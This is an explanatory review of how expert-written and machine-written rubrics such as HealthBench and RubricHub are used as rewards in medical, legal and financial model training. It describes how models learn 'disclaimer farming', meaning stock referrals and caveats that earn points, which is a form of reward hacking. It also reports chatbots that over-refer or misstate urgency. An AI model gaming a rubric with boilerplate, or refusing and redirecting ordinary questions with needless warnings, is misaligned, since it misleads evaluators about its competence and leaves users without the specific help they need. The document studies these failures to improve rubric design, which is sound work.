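# Defensive hedging and disclaimer farming in medical, legal and financial reward rubrics

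## How an expert rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric is a list of criteria with point values for scoring one answer to one question. Developers use rubrics to test language models in medicine, law and finance, and since 2025 they have also used them to train the models. The criteria come from experts or from a language model. A second model, the grader, marks whether the answer meets each criterion. Many criteria award points for caution, such as a referral to a professional, a safety warning or an admission of uncertainty. A model can collect some of these points with stock phrases that require no knowledge of the field. Raising a score this way is called disclaimer farming, a term that does not imply intent.

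In an invented example, a 68-year-old man who takes ramipril (a blood-pressure drug) and a diuretic asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. A pharmacist would tell him to avoid it, because the three drugs together can damage the kidneys, and would probably suggest paracetamol. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is a common painkiller, that everyone's situation is different, and that he should consult his doctor before starting any new medication. One rubric criterion gives four points for advising the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist, and the grader marks it as met.

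Sending this man to a doctor is good advice, but a healthy 25-year-old would have received the same sentence, and it doesn't explain why this man in particular should go. The criterion gives the stock sentence four points, the same as a referral that names the kidney risk.

### Why medicine, law and finance use rubrics

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical score called the reward, and the model is adjusted to make high-reward answers more likely. This has worked best where a program can compute the reward, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests.

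Some medical tasks can be treated the same way. The Korean company NAVER trained its medical model KMed-31B partly on examination questions, where an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. But as the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explains, an open-ended request from a patient or clinician has no single correct response, and the quality of a reply depends on its accuracy, completeness and fit with the user's situation. Law and finance have the same difficulty. For example, two competent lawyers may advise a tenant differently about withholding rent, and both may be right. For open questions like this, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had professionals write the rubrics in *PRBench*.

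For questions without an answer key, developers were already collecting human judgements about which of two answers was better and training a reward model to predict those judgements. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such reward models tend to pick up superficial features, like length and formatting, and need very large numbers of comparisons.

A rubric breaks the overall judgement into parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. It says a rubric for language models should have a clear structure and explicitly worded criteria that do not depend on one another and that different graders can check with the same result. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

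### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics of this yes-or-no kind belong to HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending where the model must reply. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that models generated most of the conversations. The criteria came from 262 physicians in 60 countries, who contributed over 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). Each criterion carries a value between −10 and +10, positive for something a good answer should do and negative for something it should not.

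The benchmark's categories give a rough idea of where its points lie. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public implementation of the test, lists completeness as 39% of the criteria, accuracy as 33%, and communication quality as only 8%. Two of the conversation themes, emergency referrals (482 conversations) and responding under uncertainty (1,071), call for caution by design. Together they make up almost a third of the benchmark. This shows that caution is a central part of what the physicians set out to measure, but not how many points boilerplate could win.

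The grader receives the conversation, the model's answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. Grading one answer can take 10 to 20 calls. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. Other teams have used different graders. NAVER, for example, used GPT-5-mini and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the published ones. Physicians are not a perfect standard either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that they were split on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them had graded.

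HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of the benchmark, keeps 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria on which physicians agreed strongly. Researchers sometimes train a model on ordinary rubrics and test it separately on these criteria.

### How the score works

The standard HealthBench score for one answer is:

**score = (points for desirable criteria met − penalties incurred) ÷ (maximum positive points)**

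The table applies it to the ibuprofen question, using an invented four-line rubric. The answer recommends paracetamol as the first choice, tells the man to check with his doctor, and says daily ibuprofen is fine for him at the dose on the packet.

| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen with ramipril and a diuretic can damage the kidneys | +8 | No | 0 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | +5 | Yes | 5 |
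| Advises speaking to a doctor or pharmacist | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| States that daily ibuprofen is safe for this man | −7 | Yes | −7 |

The answer earns 5 + 4 − 7 = 2 points. The maximum is 8 + 5 + 4 = 17, because the penalty does not count towards it. The score is therefore 2 ÷ 17, or about 0.12.

Without the sentence about the doctor, the same answer would score −2 ÷ 17, or −0.12. The referral therefore raises a dangerous answer's score above zero without making it any safer. The chatbot's original reply, which only gave the referral, scores 4 ÷ 17, or about 0.24. A single answer can score below zero, but HealthBench reports the average over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues describe the scheme as compensatory, meaning that points from one criterion can make up for points missing from another, and no minimum applies.

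### How training uses the score

Most rubric-based training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. With a rubric instead of an answer key, GRPO works as follows.

1. The training program gives the model a question and samples a group of different answers to it. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per question.
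2. The grader checks every answer against the rubric, and a formula like the one above turns the marks into a score.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely. Then it moves on to other questions and repeats the process.

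An answer's value thus depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. Suppose the model produces four answers to the ibuprofen question and none of them mentions the kidneys. Two contain the stock referral and score 0.24, while the other two meet no criterion and score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.12, so the first pair gets +1 and the second pair −1. Only the referral separates the better answers from the worse, and dividing by the standard deviation gives this small difference in points the same training signal as a large one.

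If one of the answers that scored 0 is replaced with one that explains the kidney risk, suggests paracetamol and refers the man to his doctor, the new answer scores 1.0 and raises the group average to about 0.37. The two stock answers then fall below the average, and training makes them less likely. Whether training on a rubric produces expertise or boilerplate therefore depends partly on how often the model already gives the expert answer.

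In the basic version of GRPO, every word of an answer receives the same credit, regardless of which sentence earned the points. The model comes to use a phrase more when it appears often in answers that score above their group's average, and a sentence that fits any question can appear in all of them.

### Rubrics as Rewards and machine-written rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI named the method Rubrics as Rewards in July 2025. They used the rubric score itself as the reward in expert fields, while other groups working with checklists at the time mostly used them to choose between pairs of answers or to train for safety. They assembled about 20,000 medical questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a rubric for each from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and GPT-4o labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers gave these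 labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They phrased pitfalls positively, so an answer earned points by avoiding the error.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the best variant, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating instead of adding up points. That variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on the grader's overall rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. This is good evidence that rubrics improve on an unguided rating. It is weaker evidence that the model gives better medical answers, because HealthBench is itself a rubric test and also rewards covering more of a checklist. A parallel experiment in science showed a gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. That gain is harder to attribute to checklist coverage, because the test is multiple-choice and disclaimers earn no points.

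In a side experiment directly relevant to caution, Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from training, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. When they kept only the essential criteria, the score fell to 34.9%, so the less important criteria helped. They suggest that the pitfall criteria may have made no difference because it is hard for a model to anticipate the errors that matter most.

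Developers let models write the rubrics because training needs thousands of cases, and writing that many by hand would take too much expert time. For ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, Zheng and colleagues report that writing each case took 8 to 16 hours of physician time, plus more for review.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a large public dataset of about 110,000 machine-generated pairs of questions and rubrics. Medicine supplies 27.1% of the pairs, or roughly 30,000, and the medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. The other fields are science, writing, instruction following and general chat, so law and finance have no section of their own. Several models first draft criteria for a question, each working from a sample answer and a set of general principles. A model then merges the drafts and removes duplicates. Finally, a model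 compares two strong answers and adds harder criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one.

A small model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench after training on RubricHub, passing GPT-5, which scored 67.2. KMed-31B shows why such gains are hard to interpret. It was trained on examination questions and on rubrics written by another model. In the version that reasons before answering, its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, rose from 23.80 to 51.48, while its results on four multiple-choice medical tests changed by less than 0.3 points. The training may well have taught real consultation skills that examinations miss, such as asking for missing facts, and NAVER designed its data for that purpose. But the company also observes that longer responses tend to meet more criteria, and the HealthBench score alone can't show whether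 the gain came from better consultation skills or longer responses.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics and report that every weight in their data was positive. With no negative weights, a needless warning doesn't lower an answer's score unless a criterion specifically rewards leaving it out.

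### A test and a reward

The same rubric can serve as a test or as a reward, but its faults have different consequences in each role. In a test, an easy criterion produces a measurement error. Every model that adds a referral gains the same four points, but the ranking may still be correct, and the test doesn't change the models.

Training feeds the error back into the model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes runs of 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, or about 154,000 graded answers per run. Any phrase that earns slightly more than its share of points is reinforced a little each time, and the effect accumulates. The paper's additive reward favors easy criteria because it gives fixed points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about urgency, and the model can already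 write the reminder. Mahmoud and colleagues add that the risk grows during training, since a rubric can become easier to exploit as the model adapts to it.

Developers use HealthBench to build models as well as to test them. For one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on rubrics for 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. NAVER notes that the makers of another medical model, Cura 1T, used feedback from HealthBench to refine their training data and choose among versions. Choosing a version by its test score also favours behaviour that the test scores too highly, although through a handful of human decisions rather than thousands of automatic updates.

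Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward while moving the model away from what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and proves that, across all the ways a model could behave, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any useful rubric is therefore hackable in principle, and the remaining question is how much damage training does in practice.

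*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically, as training that leaves a model worse at the true goal than the model it started from. In a traffic simulation, training for average speed led self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other cars waiting. By this standard, a model that adds a referral to otherwise unchanged answers gains points without necessarily hacking the reward. It is reward hacking once the added caution makes the answers worse overall, for example by making the one warning the user needed easy to miss.

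## What separates appropriate caution from defensive hedging

Appropriate caution depends on the facts of the case and helps the reader decide what to do. For the 68-year-old man with the sore knee, that would mean explaining the kidney risk and telling him to ask a pharmacist for a different painkiller before he takes any ibuprofen. Defensive hedging protects the speaker or the score, and is the same whatever the facts are. The chatbot hedged defensively when it told the man to consult his doctor before starting any new medication.

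Boilerplate is stock wording that fits any answer in a domain without change. Disclaimer farming uses it to satisfy caution criteria, the rubric lines that award points for caution. Defensive hedging is often boilerplate, but not always. "Because you are 68 and take ramipril, it is especially important to consult your doctor" isn't boilerplate, because it mentions the reader's age and medication. It is still defensive hedging, because the advice would be the same for any other age and drug. Boilerplate can also be appropriate caution, as when "Call an ambulance now" is said to a person having a heart attack.

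### Six forms of caution

A referral sends the reader to a professional. A caveat states a condition on which the advice depends, and a disclaimer states a limit of the speaker, such as the lack of a medical licence. A safety warning names a possible harm. A clarifying question is a request for a missing fact, and a statement of uncertainty shows the reader how far to trust a claim. Each of the six can be tailored to the facts or be boilerplate, as these invented examples show.

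| Form and case | Depends on the facts | Boilerplate |
|---|---|---|
| Referral: a tenant has received court papers | "The papers give you until 14 March to reply. Take them to a housing lawyer this week, because the court may decide without you after that." | "You should consult a qualified lawyer." |
| Caveat: a saver asks about a share fund | "This suits money you can leave alone for years, and you need yours for a house deposit next spring." | "Individual circumstances vary." |
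| Disclaimer: a woman has a swollen calf after a flight | "I can't examine your leg, and telling a clot from a strain takes an examination." | "I am an AI and this is not medical advice." |
| Safety warning: the man asks about ibuprofen | "With ramipril and your diuretic, ibuprofen can damage your kidneys." | "All medicines can have side effects." |
| Clarifying question: a worker has lost her job | "On what date did they dismiss you? The time limit for a claim may be close." | "Could you share more details?" |
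| Stated uncertainty: a man wants to move his pension | "I don't know whether your pension guarantees an income for life. If it does, moving it would give that up, so check your annual statement." | "Nobody can predict the markets." |

Each form of boilerplate needs its own count, because one can disappear while another stays. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. The researchers deliberately did not count phrases like "I suggest you consult your physician", so their figures show that the disclaimers nearly vanished but don't show what happened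 to stock referrals.

A chatbot's stated confidence is useless if it never varies, whether the chatbot always expresses doubt or always expresses high confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked each chatbot to rate the urgency of 112 invented psychiatric cases and to state its confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 in which they underrated an emergency.

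### Four marks of appropriate caution

Four marks distinguish appropriate caution from hedging:

1. It changes when a relevant fact changes.
2. It names the risk.
3. It says what to do and by when.
4. It stands where the reader will see it.

A single answer can't show whether a model's caution changes with the facts. If a woman has crushing chest pain that spreads to her left arm, a cardiologist would tell her to call an ambulance, and so would a chatbot that tells everyone to call one. Their advice would differ only in a milder case, such as a chest muscle that is sore from moving furniture. Reviewers therefore have to judge caution by a model's behaviour across cases, which they can do with paired prompts that differ in one fact.

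Caution must also change in the right direction when the facts change. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. In cases involving suicidal thoughts, the tool's caution varied in the wrong direction, with its crisis message appearing more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient described one. In borderline cases, the tool also tended to recommend less urgent care when family or friends played down the symptoms.

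Naming the risk matters most to a novice who doesn't know she needs a professional. Suppose a woman is settling her late father's estate and asks only for help wording a letter that tells her brothers when she will pay them. She doesn't know that she may have to cover his debts herself if she pays her brothers before his creditors. "You may wish to consult a solicitor" would be news to her, so the stock phrase has some value. But she can't tell from it whether the consultation is a formality, and she may well send the money first. When a risk has no single name, as with a patient's unexplained weight loss, it is enough to explain that the causes range from trivial to serious and that only tests can distinguish them.

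General practitioners call advice about what to do and when "safety-netting". *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* describes its usual form as "if x happens then do y". This form also works when there is no fixed deadline, as with a cough that will probably clear up on its own. Doctors often leave out the details. In *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019) found 390 pieces of safety-netting advice in recordings of 318 British consultations. Of the pieces of advice, 52.8% were generic ("any problems, you know where we are") and 77.7% gave no timescale.

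An answer can also hedge by listing several actions without recommending one. "See your GP, an urgent care clinic or the emergency department, depending on severity" leaves the decision to the patient. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives no credit merely for listing several possible pathways.

Models can classify a case's urgency correctly and still fail to convey it in conversation. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 527 cases with a clear level of urgency. Each model picked the level from a list and also replied as it would in conversation, and a grader judged what urgency the reply conveyed. All 12 models understated the urgency more often in conversation. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. The models also overstated urgency less often in conversation, so the problem in their replies was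 mostly too little caution.

Placement is hard to judge without considering the warning's content, because a model could print "seek emergency care if you feel unwell" at the top of every answer, where it would be easy to see but carry no information. In a contract review with eight risks, the first should be the one that might stop the client from signing, and the others can appear beside the clauses they concern. Warnings added at the end tend to be less specific to the case. Edwards and colleagues found that 44% of the advice doctors gave while planning treatment was generic, compared with 73% of the advice they gave while closing the consultation. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* reports a similar pattern, with 13 of 19 closing remarks generic, although most advice in those calls was specific.

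These marks describe a higher standard than many doctors meet in an ordinary consultation. Edwards and colleagues also did not measure whether specific advice leaves patients better off. They note that both doctors and patients have questioned the usefulness of vague advice, but this is weaker evidence than a difference in health would be.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Good wording doesn't settle whether to refer someone in the first place. That depends on how likely a serious problem is and on what each mistake would cost. Let *c* be the cost of a needless referral, *L* the loss from missing a case that needed one, and *p* the probability of serious illness. Referring costs (1 − *p*) × *c* on average, because the referral is needless only if the person turns out to be well. Not referring costs *p* × *L* on average. Referral is the better choice when the second figure is larger,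 which rearranges to:

**refer when p > c ÷ (c + L)**

If a needless referral does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 200, the threshold for referral is a 1 ÷ 201 chance of illness, or about 0.5%. A doctor who accepts those figures should refer a patient with a 1-in-100 chance of serious illness, even though 99 of every 100 such referrals will be needless. Likewise, if a lawyer charges £200 for a consultation and a missed problem would cost the client £10,000, the consultation is worth it once the chance of a problem exceeds about 2%.

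The idea dates from 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Substituting *L* for *B* and *c* for *H* gives the referral rule. The paper also warns against double counting, so if *L* already allows for the chance that the harm never happens, *p* must not allow for it again.

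The formula doesn't determine the costs of the two mistakes. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably weigh them differently. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then compared the answers to calculate the ratio of *L* to *c* implied by each model's decisions. The ratios varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

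Yamin and colleagues then returned to the cases used to test ChatGPT Health, which had sent only 48% of clear emergencies to the emergency department. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the tool, nonetheless ranked the cases well by risk. When the researchers told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it handled correctly rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. They couldn't reproduce the commercial product exactly, and the referral threshold did not explain all of its misses. Still, the result shows that a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough even when it has the medical knowledge.

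The low threshold also creates a problem for testing. If every case in a test lies above it, a model that refers everyone without reading the question gets full marks for its decisions, just as an expert would. HealthBench's emergency conversations come close to this. Linzmayer and colleagues sorted 250 of them into clear levels of urgency, and only 10 needed no more than care at home. A model that always advised seeing a doctor, without saying when, would be right that the patient needed one in 96% of these cases, compared with 76% of 180 clear cases from a Reddit medical forum. Always choosing the emergency department would match the correct level in 75% of the HealthBench cases but only 23% of the Reddit ones.

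A test of caution therefore has to include harmless and intermediate cases. The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested chose the right level of urgency for 94.4% of psychiatric emergencies, and would look close to expert if tested only on those. But they were right for only 19.6% of cases that needed an assessment within a week, which is worse than guessing among the four levels. Of their 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency.

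ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of half of the clear emergencies and recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases suitable for home care, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). Advice close to "see a doctor in the next day or two" is excessive for a minor ailment and dangerously slow for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

### How much a reader learns from a warning

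The value of a warning depends on how often people without a serious problem also get it. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache and 20 of them have a serious illness. Two chatbots each advise 19 of those 20 to see a doctor, but one also gives the same advice to 90% of the people with harmless headaches, while the other gives it to only 10%.

| | Warns 90% of harmless cases | Warns 10% of harmless cases |
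|---|---|---|
| Serious cases with a warning | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Harmless cases with a warning | 882 of 980 | 98 of 980 |
| Chance of serious illness after a warning | 2.1% | 16% |
| Chance of serious illness without a warning | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Statisticians summarise the difference with the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of warnings in serious cases divided by the rate in harmless ones. For the first chatbot it is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so a warning barely raises the probability of a serious headache above the initial 2%. For the second it is 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5, so a warning raises that probability about eightfold. A test made only of serious headaches would score both chatbots at 95%.

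With the 0.5% threshold from above, the first chatbot's warnings don't change what anyone should do. People who get no warning still have a 1% chance of serious illness, so they should see a doctor too. If all 1,000 go, the 980 needless visits add up to a loss of 980 units. With the second chatbot, the 883 people who get no warning can stay at home. One of them is seriously ill, which is a loss of 200 units, and the 98 needless visits bring the total to 298.

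The same arithmetic applies to clarifying questions. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of actions. When asking for more information was one of four options, Jev chose it in only 3 of the 37 cases that needed it. When the researchers asked separately whether the information was sufficient, Jev flagged 36 of the 37, but also 54 of the 98 cases that already contained enough. Of all the cases, 27% needed more information, compared with 40% of those Jev flagged. The rise in recall alone therefore makes Jev look far better at telling the two kinds of case apart than it was.

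Real referrals can be much more informative than this. In the main comparison by Yamin and colleagues, every model except GPT-5-mini sent 94–100% of emergencies and 12–28% of other cases to the emergency department, so their likelihood ratios were above 3.

A likelihood ratio describes what a reader could learn from a warning, which isn't always what they do learn. Someone who has used a chatbot for months will have noticed that it recommends a doctor for everything, but a first-time user may mistake a stock warning for a real alarm.

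### Defensive medicine

Doctors face a similar pull towards excessive caution when they fear a lawsuit. *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, defined defensive medicine as ordering tests, procedures or visits, or avoiding risky patients, mainly to reduce the risk of being sued. Doctors need not be conscious of this motive, since a defensive habit can become so customary that they forget where it came from. A language model trained on a rubric can learn to hedge defensively without having any motive.

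The agency also found that most defensive medicine does patients some good. Fear of liability leads doctors to order care with a very small expected benefit and a high cost. Under the threshold formula, if a missed illness does 200 units of harm to the patient and a lawsuit does another 200 to the doctor, a doctor who counts both will refer when the chance of illness is above 0.25% instead of 0.5%. A rubric that rewards referrals and never penalises needless ones sets *c*, the penalty for a needless referral, to zero for the model, so the threshold also falls to zero and the model's best policy is to refer everybody.

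Surveys suggest that defensive medicine is very common. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania physicians in six high-risk specialties, and nine out of ten reported practising it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005). *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims* reports that 86.8% of 1,797 Egyptian doctors surveyed in 2023 admitted making unnecessary referrals.

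Estimates of how much care is defensive are far smaller. The Office of Technology Assessment gave doctors written cases without mentioning that the study was about malpractice. In the case that drew the most defensive answers, a 15-year-old boy had a minor head injury from a skateboard fall. Almost half of the doctors would have ordered a CT scan, and 45% of those would have done so mainly for fear of a lawsuit. Overall, the agency put consciously defensive care at less than 8% of diagnostic procedures, and considered that an overestimate because it had chosen cases likely to prompt defensive choices. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the effect of a rule that bars active-duty US military patients from suing over care in military hospitals. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits lowered inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

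The two kinds of figures are compatible, because a doctor who orders one defensive scan a month can truthfully report practising defensive medicine. Direct surveys may also exaggerate, as the Office of Technology Assessment warned, because doctors have a political interest in the answer. The military study is better evidence about the effect of an incentive, because it compares what doctors did under different liability rules. It suggests that liability has a modest effect on doctors, who have other reasons to avoid defensive care. A model trained on a rubric has no similar restraint unless the rubric or another part of its training supplies one.

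### The case for generic disclaimers

A generic disclaimer takes a few seconds to read and might prevent the loss of a life or a home. It also covers facts the model doesn't have. The man with the sore knee may have kidney disease that he didn't mention, and "check with your doctor" guards against that and other unmentioned risks. The low referral threshold strengthens this argument, since someone with a new, unexamined symptom can easily have more than a 0.5% chance of serious illness. The developer also has good legal reason to make clear that an AI model holds no professional licence, although courts and regulators have their own tests for whether a boilerplate warning counts.

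Many users are also still deciding whether to seek help. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, because users may mistake fluent text for advice that a clinician has approved. They also want the wording to reflect the seriousness of the case, which a generic sentence can't do. In their data, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies. They did not test whether disclaimers changed readers' behavior, so the benefit remains an assumption.

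The main objection to repeating generic warnings is warning fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to warnings that are too frequent or too often irrelevant. The best measurements come from hospital and clinic software. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that the clinician would accept a given reminder, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders with a further 10% drop. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Earlier studies had found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, often with good reason.

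Acceptance of newly introduced reminders, however, did not decline over time. This suggests that the number and repetition of reminders cause more of the problem than familiarity does, although the study was observational and covered only six new reminders. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of hospital monitoring devices, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts, including staff ignoring or disabling alarms. All of this evidence concerns professionals who see thousands of alerts a year. Patients reading a chatbot's answers may tire of warnings more slowly, or may never have paid much attention to them.

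Generic referrals also cause harm when people follow them. *CARE-Bench* notes that needless urgent visits add to crowding in emergency departments, which delays care for others. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports that AI tools recommended too much care in 8–29% of cases. In one of the studies it covers, 60% of users who received such advice intended to follow it. In another, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Overcautious advice can therefore send some people to hospital unnecessarily while others ignore a warning meant for them.

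Facts the chatbot can't see justify caution, but they rarely require a generic disclaimer. The chatbot could ask the man whether he has ever had kidney trouble, or tell him that kidney disease would make ibuprofen even more dangerous. Either would address the missing fact and explain why it matters. A developer can state the model's general limits once, outside the answers, where the notice doesn't distract from the warning about his kidneys. A rubric that gives points for the same notice in every answer rewards the kind of repetition that Ancker and colleagues found clinicians ignored.

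## How physicians grade caution in students and in AI models

Medical schools faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Students learn what earns marks, much as a model learns what earns reward, and early clinical examinations gave many of their marks for thoroughness.

### Checklists in clinical examinations

Since the 1970s, medical schools have tested practical skills with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Students move through timed stations. At a typical station, an actor plays the same patient for every student, and an examiner ticks off items on a checklist, such as asking about allergies. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* explains that a panel of experts agrees on the items beforehand. HealthBench grades AI models in much the same way.

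Examiners can also give a global rating, which is one overall judgement of the student's performance. Cunnington, Neville and Norman compared global ratings with detailed checklists on 96 medical students who went through the same eight stations. Examiners marked 39 of the students with checklists and 57 with a global rating at each station. The global ratings were as reliable as the checklists.

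Checklist scores may not rise with expertise. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents (doctors still in training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each participant held two 15-minute interviews with actors playing psychiatric patients, and an examiner marked every interview with a yes-or-no checklist and a global rating. The practising physicians received significantly better global ratings than the other two groups, but significantly worse checklist scores.

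This is probably because experienced doctors recognise a familiar pattern early and ask only the questions that would confirm it or rule it out, so they earn no checklist points for the questions they skip. But the study was small, with 42 participants and two cases. The three groups did not differ significantly in diagnostic accuracy, so the only evidence that the physicians performed better comes from the global ratings.

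The man who asks about ibuprofen shows how this can happen. Suppose a checklist has ten items worth one point each. Nine are routine questions and advice, and the tenth is explaining the kidney risk. A student who covers the nine routine items but doesn't explain the kidney risk scores 9. An experienced doctor who asks only about the man's other medicines and any kidney trouble, then explains the risk, scores 3.

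### Key-feature examinations

Written examinations had the same fault. In the patient-management problems that became popular in the 1960s and 1970s, candidates read a short case and chose from long lists of questions, tests and treatments. Useful choices earned points and harmful ones lost them. A candidate who chose almost everything that might help could score very well, while an experienced doctor who went straight to the diagnosis missed many points. Each problem also took a long time, so an examination had room for only a few, and a candidate's score on one case was a poor predictor of their score on the next.

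Georges Bordage and Gordon Page developed an alternative for the Medical Council of Canada, which runs the country's licensing examination. Their questions test only the key features of a case, meaning the critical steps in resolving it, especially those where candidates tend to go wrong. The questions also limit the number of answers, for example by asking for "up to two" actions, and a candidate who exceeds the limit typically scores zero on that question. Because each case takes only a few minutes, one examination can cover dozens.

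A key-feature question about the sore knee might ask for the single most important thing to tell the man. "Check with your doctor before starting a new medicine" would get no credit, because the answer key would require the kidney risk. Listing ten warnings wouldn't help either, because only one answer is allowed. But the format works only when experts can say in advance which decisions are critical, and it doesn't test whether a candidate can explain those decisions to a worried patient.

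*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, which lists key-feature problems among its sources, applies similar ideas to AI models. On its five-point scale for expressing uncertainty, an answer that says "please consult a doctor" without discussing the specific uncertainty earns 2, while one that names the source of the uncertainty earns 3. A model that fails to ask for an essential fact can normally earn no more than 2 for seeking information, however many other relevant questions it asks. Its authors have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

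### The case for better checklists

Checklists also have defenders, who blame the choice of items. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, began with six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians then picked out the items that helped to distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers scored 155 final-year students on both the long and the short lists:

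| | Long checklists | Short checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors' marking (kappa, which corrects for chance) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well items separated strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability of the scores | 0.504 | 0.533 |

The short lists did better on every measure, although the gain in generalizability was slight. The remaining items were not significantly harder overall. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, which adds noise to the scores. A stock referral is similar, since a model can produce it without using any facts of the case.

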